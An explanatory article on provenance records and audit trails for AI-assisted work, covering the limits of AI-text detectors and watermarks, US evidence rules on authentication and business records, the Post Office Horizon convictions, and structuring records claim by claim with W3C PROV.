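# Provenance records and audit trails for documents and code made with AI assistance

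## What a provenance record is, and why finished text cannot replace it

A provenance record is structured data that records where the parts of a piece of work came from and what people and machines did to them. Art dealers and archivists have long used "provenance" to mean the history of an object's owners. For a report or program made with an AI system's help, the history instead covers which passages the system produced, which a person wrote, what sources went in, and who tested the result.

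An audit trail is a time-ordered log of actions that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later reconstruct what happened. For example, it might show that the assistant opened a spreadsheet at 14:02 and returned a number at 14:03. A provenance record differs mainly in being organised by the parts of the finished work, so a reader who doubts one sentence can go straight to that sentence's history. Software can build a provenance record from an audit trail, or a person can write one by hand.

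A *work product* is a document, piece of code or analysis that someone makes for others to rely on. A *claim* is one statement in a document that can be true or false, or that someone must answer for. In a good record, a reader can look up three things about any claim. The *origin entry* shows who or what produced it and from which sources. The *check entry* shows who checked it, by which method, when, and with what result. The *sign-off*, a named person's signed statement that they checked something and answer for it, shows who is responsible if the claim turns out to be wrong.

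Three tools from cryptography make a record hard to alter unnoticed. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Anyone who kept a report's hash can therefore check whether a copy matches the original. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. It ties a file to a key, but tying the key to a person takes separate evidence. A *trusted timestamp* is an outside party's signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time. The outside party needs only the hash and never has to see the file.

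### Ana's report

Suppose Ana, an analyst, writes a short report on her city's buses with an AI assistant, and her colleague Ben reviews it before it goes to the city council. The people, city and figures are invented. The report makes four claims.

| Claim | Sentence in the report | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The city's buses carried 41.3 million passengers in 2025. | The assistant found the figure in a table that the transit agency publishes. |
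| C2 | Running the six busiest routes every ten minutes would cost $3.8 million a year. | The assistant wrote a script, and the script computed the cost. |
| C3 | Section 14 of the state Transit Act requires a public hearing before any route closes. | The assistant supplied the citation. |
| C4 | The council should fund ten-minute service before it opens any new route. | Ana wrote the sentence, and the assistant proofread it. |

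A council member who receives the report sees only the middle column. The two numbers look alike, although one came from a table and the other from a program that no human wrote. Ben's name on the cover does not show whether he reran the script, looked up section 14 or proofread the report. Ana's byline suggests that she answers for everything in it, and she may mean to. Readers also used to infer from a byline that whoever typed a legal citation had looked at something first. That inference no longer holds when an AI assistant is used, because C3 can reach the council without anyone having opened the statute.

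### Four histories behind one text

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates, from the wording alone, whether a machine wrote a text. If detectors worked perfectly they would still leave the questions about checking and responsibility open, but they might at least settle who or what produced each passage. Much of the difficulty lies in mixed writing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLY*, a paper on a writing platform that records how a text comes about, list four writing histories that a detector cannot reliably identify:

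- A person drafts and an AI polishes. The final text does not reveal how far the polishing went.
- A person drafts in one language and an AI translates. Every word a reader sees is the machine's, every idea is the writer's, and nobody can recover the original from the translation.
- A person writes alone, in a style that resembles an AI's. The style attracts suspicion that the writer has not earned.
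- An AI drafts and a person polishes. The person's wording covers the machine's substance.

An employer or journal that allows AI polishing and forbids AI drafting would accept the first and reject the last, so the difference matters.

Detectors have become good at recognising text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but they do much worse on mixtures, so "cannot reliably identify" is more accurate than "cannot tell apart". In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took reviews of scientific papers from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have been used, and had language models polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. The commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews and caught 98.3% of those a model had written from the paper and some reviewing guidelines.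 Of the human reviews that a model had polished, Pangram labelled 74.7% "Human" and 3.1% "AI", while another detector, GPTZero, labelled 3.4% "AI". The NeurIPS conference handled over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and a 3% error rate on that many would mean about 2,250 false accusations. Where a model had expanded a person's own key points into a full review, Pangram labelled 92.6% "AI" and 5.8% "Mixed".

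In the same experiments, models that Saha and colleagues asked to polish a review sometimes added new content, more often when the prompt included the paper under review or lacked an explicit instruction to preserve the substance. Ana may sincerely believe that the assistant only proofread C4, but she could be mistaken. A record of the text before and after the edit would show whether the assistant added anything.

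AI detectors have mistaken human writing for AI output when the styles were similar. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so actual AI help made them look more human. Schnell also cites a later study of graduate-admission essays, in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. A detector's performance depends heavily on whether the texts resemble the ones it was trained on.

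Newer research directly addresses mixed authorship. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) splits authorship into a creator and an editor, which yields four classes instead of two. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D2C-Routing*, similarly separate the origin of the content from that of the wording. With false alarms limited to 1%, their system found on average 86% of the texts in each class. On another dataset, without retraining, it scored 0.23 on a four-way scale where 1 is perfect. Its hardest case was AI content in human wording, the fourth history on the list above. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific text, labeled at least 90% of AI-written peer reviews as AI-generated and at most 3% of polished ones, but its public demonstration groups polished text with human text and reports only fully generated text.

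*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to what a record would contain. It estimates word by word what an AI edited. Given one edited and one unedited word at random, it rates the edited one as more likely to be edited 88.5% of the time. That is impressive for a program that sees only the final text, but it is far from reliable enough to serve as a record entry. More training also cannot make it score deleted words, because they are not in the final text. If the assistant had cut "roughly" from C2, the scores would not show the cut.

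### The smallest possible error

Some of these failures will shrink with better software. Schnell uses a standard result from statistical decision theory to show what will remain.

Suppose that every text comes wholly from a person or wholly from a machine, and that the two are equally common. Give the detector perfect knowledge of two numbers for each possible text $x$: $P_H(x)$, the probability that the human source produces exactly that text, and $P_A(x)$, the probability that the AI source does. The best rule is to name whichever source is likelier to have produced $x$. The rule fails when the text came from the less likely source after all, so $x$ contributes $\frac{1}{2}\min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\}$ to the average error. Adding up those minimums over all possible texts gives the overlap between the sources. One minus the overlap is the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 for identical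 sources to 1 for sources that share no text at all. The smallest average error that any detector can reach is therefore

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\right]$$

At a TV of 0, the detector can do no better than a coin toss. At 0.9, it gets one text in twenty wrong. Zero error requires a TV of 1, which would mean that a person could never write a text that a machine might write.

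The formula does not rule out detection in general. A longer text can hold more evidence, and results on peer reviews of about 350 words suggest that purely human and purely machine writing overlap little at that length. But a provenance record has to work claim by claim, and C1 is nine words long. Many people and many models would write it in exactly those words.

The limit is even stricter for detecting whether someone checked the text, because a check that finds no errors changes no words. If Ben tested one copy of the report line by line and never opened another, the two could be identical, and no classifier working from the text could do better than chance at identifying the one he tested.

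Even a good detector's results need careful interpretation, because their reliability depends on how common AI writing is among the essays it checks. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right.

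Real writing can also mix human and machine work, which breaks the assumption that each text comes from only one of them. A label such as "AI-written" reduces this history to a yes or no, using a rule that somebody chose, such as whether the machine produced the first draft, most of the words, or the main argument. A detector that learns one rule perfectly can still be useless to a reader who cares about another. An accusation requires showing that the text resembles machine output, that a machine produced it, that a particular person used the machine, and that the use broke a rule. Each of these claims needs evidence that the one before it does not provide.

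### What a watermark adds

A watermark makes machine text easier to detect by changing the text as the model writes it. A language model often has several equally good next words and picks among them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method the company is adding to its Claude models, in which a secret key and the few preceding words replace the ordinary random number generator. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance. In Schnell's terms, the watermark changes $P_A$ and so makes the machine's texts differ more from human ones.

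Watermarking helps identify AI-generated text in long, unedited passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its system, textGrain. With false alarms held to about 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (some 150 words) on psychology and in about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

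A watermark test gives different results for the four histories. Proofreading may leave no detectable mark, because nearly all the words remain the person's. A translation carries the mark throughout, although the ideas are the writer's. Whether an AI draft keeps the mark depends on how much the person rewrites. The watermark helps most with human text in an AI-like style, which should carry no mark, because the test ignores the stylistic habits that mislead other detectors. But a missing mark does not prove that no AI took part. The text may contain too little of the mark to detect, or the writer may have used a model that doesn't add one. Anthropic promises marking from launch only for models that reach the EU on or after August 2, 2026, and customers who use OpenAI's models through its API get the mark only if they switch it on.

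A watermark would be hard to detect in Ana's report. A model has little choice in how it writes figures and statute names and not much more in how it writes code, and Ana wrote the sentence for C4 herself. The report might therefore show no watermark even though an AI system contributed to all four claims.

Finding a watermark in a text doesn't prove very much. According to Anthropic, a watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it, and carries no information about the user, authorship or legal responsibility. An attacker can also plant a false watermark so that a detector attributes text to a model that never wrote it, which *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) calls spoofing. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations",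 and for now it opens its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

### Origin and truth

A provenance record instead leaves the text alone and gives the reader something else to examine beside it. Schnell's paper includes a simple account of how it was made: the author chose the problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and generated portions of early drafts, the author rewrote most sections and checked the literature, two AI models criticised the result, and the author takes full responsibility. No detector could have recovered this history from the prose. The account also shows that one person can take responsibility for a whole text with mixed origins. But like any statement from memory, it describes the paper in general rather than particular sentences, and the reader has to take the author's word for it.

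Signatures and timestamps can repair part of that weakness, but as Schnell points out, a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Even a true and complete history can end in a false claim. The record for C1 might correctly give the address of the agency's table, the exact cell, the hash of the file and the time of retrieval, but the agency might have counted every transfer as a new passenger. The log for C2 might show exactly which script ran, but the script might have left out weekend service. Language models sometimes invent citations, but C3 could be wrong even if the assistant copied section 14 faithfully from an official page, because the legislature might have since repealed it. C4 is a recommendation, which no source can make true, so the useful entry is Ana's sign-off.

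So origin entries need check entries beside them, and what a check establishes depends on its method. If Ben compared C1 with the table, the comparison showed only that the assistant copied the number correctly. To learn that the number was wrong, someone would have had to ask the agency how it counts. The origin entry is still useful when the agency publishes a correction, because Ana can then find every sentence that relied on the old table.

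## What courts require before they trust a record

A provenance record is useful only if people who had no part in making it can rely on it, and courts have long experience deciding when outsiders may rely on a record. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. Few provenance records will become court exhibits, but the rules are a well-tested guide to what a sceptic should see before believing one.

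Suppose that Ana and Ben work for a consulting firm. Relying on C2, the council funds the ten-minute service. It costs $5.6 million a year instead of $3.8 million, and the city sues the firm for careless work. The firm wants to show the jury its provenance record, made up of the log of the assistant's session, the script, and Ben's check entry, "Reran the script, same total." Lawyers call the side that offers a piece of evidence its *proponent* (here the firm) and the side that resists it the *opponent* (here the city). The firm offers the record to prove that Ana and Ben took care. It cannot use the record to prove that $3.8 million was right, since the actual cost was higher.

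### Authentication

*Authentication* means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901(a) sets a low standard, requiring only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. A judge who suspects that a log is forged should still admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is.

Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet the standard. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). Ana could look at a printout and testify that it shows her session with the assistant, and most judges would accept that. But Ana saw the chat window, not the software writing the log. Rule 901(b)(9) fits a machine's log better because it allows evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The firm would call whoever runs its recording software to explain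 how the program captures each action and how the firm knows it works.

Lawyers seldom use Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found nineteen federal opinions that discussed the rule between January 2020 and April 1, 2026, twelve civil and seven criminal. The evidence was admitted, or could have been, in twelve of them. The proponent had used the rule in only two cases. The court named it as a suitable method in ten, and the opponent cited it in eight, often to complain that the proponent had not used it. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions also mentioned a witness with knowledge. The sample is small, and logs that nobody challenged would not appear in it. Still, the counts suggest that when a computer record is challenged, lawyers usually look for a person who can vouch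 for it.

Some of these courts required more than proof that the item was genuine. A federal court in New York refused to admit the government's spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because their certificate of authenticity did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. A Mississippi court rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded the data. The essay criticises such rulings for confusing authenticity with reliability, which other rules cover. The distinction matters for Ana's firm because her log could be genuine and still omit half of what happened in her session.

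### Business records

Once the firm authenticates the record, the city would next object that it is *hearsay*, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it states is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. Ben's entry is hearsay if the firm uses it to prove that he reran the script. The firm could call Ben to testify, but he may have left or may not remember one check among hundreds.

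The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), lets the entry in without Ben if the firm can show that:

- someone with knowledge made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- the firm kept the record in the course of an activity that it regularly carries on;
- the firm made such records as a regular practice.

A custodian or other qualified witness can establish these points. The witness must know how the firm keeps its records but need not have seen Ben type anything. The judge must find the three conditions more likely true than not, a stricter standard than the one for authentication. The opponent can still defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

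Courts trust routine records because businesses depend on them and suffer when they are wrong. A firm therefore has a good argument that courts should trust its check entries if it fills them in for every report and uses them, but a poor one if it fills them in only for clients that seem likely to sue.

Ana's log also contains entries that no person wrote. If the recording software noted that the assistant ran the script at 14:03, the hearsay rule probably does not apply. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that nobody can cross-examine a machine. The difficult entry is a sentence that the assistant wrote about its own work, such as "I checked the fares against the agency's table." It reads like Ben's entry, but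 there is no witness to question about it, and the software recorded only that the assistant produced the sentence. The firm would do better to rely on the log entry showing that the assistant opened the table.

Since a live custodian is expensive, Rule 902(11) lets the firm use a written certification instead. The firm must give the city notice before trial and a chance to inspect both the record and the certification. A certified record must still meet the business-records requirements. Furman describes recent federal prosecutions that failed to prove that a defendant or victim was legally an Indian because the government's certified tribal records did not meet them. The federal public defenders thought such records were fairly easy to certify and blamed the Department of Justice (DOJ).

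### Records made for a dispute

The leading case on records made with a lawsuit in mind is *Palmer v. Hoffman*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1943. Two days after a train hit a car at a crossing, the engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a state regulator. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record, arguing that it routinely took such statements after accidents. The Court agreed with the lower courts that the statement should stay out because its main use was in litigating, not in railroading. If routine alone were enough, any company could create its own evidence by regularly recording its version of events.

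Under the decision, courts can still admit a record that a firm keeps partly for self-protection. They routinely admit the charts hospitals keep with lawsuits in mind, because nurses and doctors also use them to treat patients. A provenance record has a stronger case for admission when the firm uses it for ordinary work, such as correcting old reports.

Now suppose that Ben wrote nothing when he reviewed the report in March, and the firm asked him to fill in the check entries in June, after the city complained. Those entries fail the "at or near the time" condition, and *Palmer* is a further obstacle. Ben may still testify from memory and use his June notes to refresh it, but the city can see the notes and point out when he wrote them. The city could also use them against the firm, because the hearsay rule does not protect a party from its own statements.

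If software recorded a session in March and a firm exported the log in June, courts will generally treat the entries as March data, not as a record written in June. The firm would have to show that the entries date from March.

### Certificates and hashes

Two rules that took effect in December 2017 reduce the need for technical witnesses by letting a qualified person certify a record instead. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system. The person certifies that the process produces an accurate result, which replaces the testimony that Rule 901(b)(9) would otherwise require. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The person certifies that a process of digital identification shows the copy to be true, which usually means comparing hashes.

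For Ana's report, the firm's systems administrator could sign a 902(13) certificate for the recording software, and a forensic technician could sign a 902(14) certificate for the copy of the log on Ana's laptop. If the assistant's maker holds a fuller log on its own servers, someone there would ordinarily have to certify it, because the consulting firm does not know how those servers work.

The 902(14) certificate shows only that the exhibit matches the file that was on the laptop when the technician copied it in June. It cannot show that the file had stayed the same since March unless somebody took a hash in March. The 902(13) certificate settles only authenticity, so the city may still argue that the information is unreliable. Neither certificate removes a hearsay objection to what Ben wrote.

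### Chain of custody

A *chain of custody* is an account of everyone who held an item and what they did to it, from collection to court. For example, a police officer finds a bag of white powder in a car on Friday afternoon, seals it in an evidence bag, and signs and dates the seal. On Monday morning a clerk enters the evidence bag in the property room's register. On Tuesday a chemist notes that the seal is intact, weighs and tests the powder, and reseals the bag. Custody matters more for the powder than for a pistol with a serial number, because one white powder looks like another.

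The register has no entry for the weekend, when the bag was in the officer's locked car. At trial the defence argues that somebody could have swapped the powder. Most judges would admit the powder anyway. The signed seal was unbroken on Tuesday, so a reasonable jury could find that the chemist tested the powder the officer found, and Rule 901(a) requires nothing more. The gap then affects the *weight* of the evidence, meaning how far the jury believes it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court described this as the normal treatment of gaps. A bad enough gap can still keep an item out. If the seal was broken and the powder weighed twice as much as on Friday, no reasonable jury could be confident that it was the same powder.

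Files need a chain of custody too, but who could change a file matters more than who held it. Suppose Ana's log sat for three months in a shared folder that eleven colleagues could edit before the firm's lawyer copied it. The city's lawyer would ask who opened the folder, whether the system kept a list of changes, and why the firm had no hash from March. The judge would probably still admit the log, but the firm would then have to persuade a jury that had heard those answers.

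A gap in the log is a different weakness. If Ana spent an hour with the assistant on her own phone, where the firm's software did not run, the log could have a perfect chain of custody and still omit the hour when the assistant excluded weekend service. Her lawyers should check for such gaps before the city's lawyers find them.

### Proposed Rule 707

So far the firm has used the log only to prove what people and software did. Offering an AI system's output as proof that the output is correct raises a different problem. If a human expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the proponent to show that the expert's methods are reliable. If no expert testifies, Rule 702 may not apply. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the extreme example that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer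 from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards, but the output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with DOJ dissenting. By the time comments closed on February 16, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings.

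Commenters disagreed on several points. Supporters of the proposed rule included the American College of Trial Lawyers, whose *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* emphasises that AI output often functions as expert testimony and that parties should not be able to avoid the safeguards for experts by using a machine. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The witnesses at the first hearing were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026).

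The most interesting objection came from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for business interests, which applauded the rule's goal but argued that its text would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is that setting out how AI output can be admitted without an expert invites lawyers to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Roth has the stronger argument about the wording, because a rule that adds conditions cannot make evidence legally easier to admit. It is harder to predict whether the rule would make lawyers more willing to try.

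On May 7, 2026 the committee rewrote the rule and then decided not to send it forward. Furman's report gives the new text, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. The proponent would have to give notice and show that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. That showing would ordinarily require an expert, but in "exceptional circumstances" the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

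Under the accompanying draft note, judges should review, among other things, what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A party with a good audit trail would find it easier to satisfy such a rule. The note also says that when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown them to be reliable, although validation studies that show a low error rate could overcome this.

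If Ana's firm did want to prove that C2 was correct, perhaps because it blames the overrun on the city's management, the two sides could dispute whether the draft applies. The city could argue that the $3.8 million is a product of artificial intelligence because a language model wrote the script. The firm could answer that the script only does ordinary arithmetic, which an engineer can read line by line. Saving the script and its inputs would help the firm either way, since an engineer could use them to explain the calculation to the jury.

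The new text is so different that the committee would have to publish it for comment again, and it could take effect no earlier than December 2029. Until then, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI output.

### Draft Rule 901(c) and the October 2026 meeting

The committee has also been drafting a rule on *deepfakes*, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated with generative AI. Under draft Rule 901(c), an opponent who claims that AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The proponent must then convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because a convincing fake can fool an honest witness.

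Though recordings prompted the draft, its definition of generative AI includes text, so a provenance record could fall under it. If the city accused the firm of having a model write the whole log in June, Ana's testimony would be enough under the present rules for the log to go to the jury. The draft would require more from both sides. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a list of facts that could support an accusation, from a September 2026 memo by the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra. They include missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, gaps in custody and the absence of the original file. Another is the proponent's known use of generative AI tools, which would be true of everyone who offers a provenance record for AI-assisted work. That fact should count for little on its own, but it gives such people a reason to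 keep the original file and its timestamps.

DOJ opposes publishing the draft. Its representative told the committee in May that existing rules are adequate and that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from the notice requirement. One committee member thought the rule premature because faking evidence is a crime, which already deters most litigants. There is also little evidence so far that fakes are common. Of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to a federal indictment, though nobody has established that AI made the recordings. The committee learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

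The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on October 15, 2026. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future, and a Meta product director said that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic media. The symposium was supposed to help decide whether the two drafts "are necessary", in the words of *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents corporations and defence lawyers. The experts' warnings strengthened the case for looking at a file's history but did not produce a rule. Five days later, Brinsa still described 901(c) as an unapproved working draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"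 the whole AI project.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The British Post Office's Horizon cases show what can happen when courts trust a computer's records too readily. Horizon is an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The subpostmasters who run the branches had to make good any shortfall. When Horizon showed one, the Post Office often demanded the money from them, and it prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases.

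The law on computer evidence had changed just as Horizon arrived. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Critics, including the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the requirement burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed it. From April 2000 the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Judges had developed it for devices such as traffic lights and speedometers.

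A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly by pointing to a fault, but Fujitsu held Horizon's error records and detailed audit data, and the Post Office often failed to obtain the data or hand it over. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for disclosure about Horizon before her trial. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

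In December 2019, in a case brought by some 550 subpostmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure. In May 2024 Parliament took the highly unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute. The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025, but Parliament had not replaced it by the end of that year. Part of the difficulty is drafting a rule that would cover a system like Horizon without requiring an expert for every breath test and text message.

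Horizon had an audit trail, but one side controlled it and the other had to prove it wrong. American law assigns the burden better, since the party offering the record must show that the process behind it is accurate. But a written certificate under Rule 902(13) can meet that burden, and an opponent who cannot see the software's list of known bugs may be unable to challenge it. If Ana's firm relies on a recording tool, the city should be able to see the tool's error history as well as the log.

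### Five tests for a record

The same few requirements recur in these rules and failures. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) lists similar tools that the Council recommends to judges for digital evidence: authentication, reliability, weight, chain of custody and cross-examination. For a provenance record, these requirements amount to five tests.

| Test | What a reader needs to know | Where the city would attack Ana's record |
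|---|---|---|
| Identity | This is the record of this piece of work. | The log may belong to an earlier draft of the report. |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record since its creation. | Nobody took a hash until June. |
| Custody | Who held the record, and who could have changed or replaced it. | Eleven colleagues could edit the folder. |
| Reliability of the process | The recording method captures what happened, and its known errors and blind spots are open to inspection. | The software did not run on Ana's phone. |
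| A person who can be questioned | Somebody with knowledge can explain the record and answer for it. | Ben has left, and his entry does not say how he reran the script. |

Passing one test does not make up for failing another. As Horizon shows, a process that looks reliable gives little assurance when the people who know its faults do not disclose them.

The tests matter most for events that nobody can repeat. A reader who doubts C3 can open the Transit Act, and one who doubts C2 can rerun the script if the firm has saved it with its inputs. But no one can go back to March and watch Ben work, so the city and the jury can rely only on his word and the record to decide whether he checked anything.

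## What a record says about each claim

A record can pass every test a judge might apply and still be useless to a council member who doubts one sentence, if nobody can match the record's entries to that sentence. Matching them depends on how the record is structured. The usual starting point for that structure is PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance adopted in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body.

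### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes any history with three kinds of thing. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a sentence or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, an organisation or a running program that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. Seven core relations connect them. Six are enough to draw C1, the sentence about 41.3 million passengers:

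- The drafting session (an activity) `used` Ana's request and the agency's table.
- The sentence C1 `wasGeneratedBy` the drafting session.
- C1 `wasDerivedFrom` the table.
- The drafting session `wasAssociatedWith` the assistant.
- The assistant `actedOnBehalfOf` Ana.
- The table `wasAttributedTo` the transit agency.

A reader can follow one path from C1 to the table and the agency that published it, and another through the session and the assistant to Ana. The remaining relation, `wasInformedBy`, connects two activities when one uses something that the other produced. Ben's check `wasInformedBy` the drafting session, because he tested a sentence that the session produced.

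Entities have fixed aspects so that a record can tell versions apart. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may be two entities, with the drive between the cities as an activity. If the agency corrects its table in May, the corrected table is a new entity, and C1 still derives from the old one. If Ana rewords C1, the new sentence is a *revision*, which PROV defines as a special kind of derivation.

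An activity can use a source that has no effect on the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The standard does not specify when one thing counts as derived from another. The problem is worse with AI assistants, which often open many documents for one answer. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for judging which documents influenced an answer, separates those the AI nominally used from those its output was sensitive to. If the assistant had opened both the agency's table and a newspaper article that gave the same figure, the log would show that it used both, but not which one C1 came from.

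PROV can also describe where a record itself came from. A *bundle* is a named set of provenance statements that PROV treats as an entity, so it can have its own author and date. The software's log of Ana's session would be one bundle and Ben's notes another, and the city's lawyer could see if Ben had written his notes in June.

PROV lacks a vocabulary for the specific things people do with a chatbot. *LLMography* (2026) lists prompts, corrections, rejected alternatives and human validation among the things that general provenance models leave unspecified. Anyone can add attributes for these, but two firms that each invent their own may not be able to use each other's records.

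### Document, paragraph, sentence or claim

PROV also doesn't specify how large an entity should be. A single record for the whole document would be easy to keep, but it would show only that Ana and an assistant both worked on the text. A record for each paragraph would be little better if C3 and C4 shared one, since the assistant supplied C3 and Ana wrote C4. Software can easily find sentences, and each of Ana's four claims fills one, but she could have put two claims in the same sentence: "The city's buses carried 41.3 million passengers in 2025, and running the six busiest routes every ten minutes would cost $3.8 million a year." The passenger and cost figures have different histories, and a single check entry for the sentence could not show that Ben had tested only one of them.

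*Conflicted Records* (2026) gives each claim in an AI-written catalogue a stable identifier, such as "C1", so that a maintainer can keep one statement in an entry and delete another. This is impossible if the system can only accept or reject whole entries. The identifier stays with the claim when Ana moves the sentence to another page, whereas "page 2, line 4" would then point to something else. Other formats use units suited to their material. C2PA, a standard for signed file histories, attaches its statements to a file, and Agent Trace, a format for AI-written code, uses ranges of lines.

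### Splitting a text into claims

Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers have worked for years on splitting sentences into separate claims, because a program finds evidence more easily for one statement at a time. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) sets four requirements for the claims. Each should contain at most one independently checkable assertion. Together they should cover the sentence and keep every name and number in it, and no two should be near-duplicates.

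Tran and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He", which nobody can check on its own, so their program replaces the pronoun with the name. Not every "and" should be split, because some join items in a list, as in "Paris and Berlin". On a sample of 200 claims, searching for words such as "and" and "because" gave a false-alarm rate of 19%, against 4% for a method that analyses the grammar. A language model can repair a bad split, but it may create a new compound claim while removing an old one, so Tran and colleagues allow only one repair attempt per sentence.

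Splitting claims too finely also causes errors. Suppose someone broke C3 into "The state Transit Act has a section 14" and "State law requires a public hearing before any route closes." Both could be true while C3 was false, because the requirement might be in section 22. C2 is a borderline case because it states a cost and also assumes that somebody has correctly identified the six busiest routes. Keeping C2 whole is reasonable if its origin entry lists the route ranking among the sources, so that a checker knows to look at the ranking.

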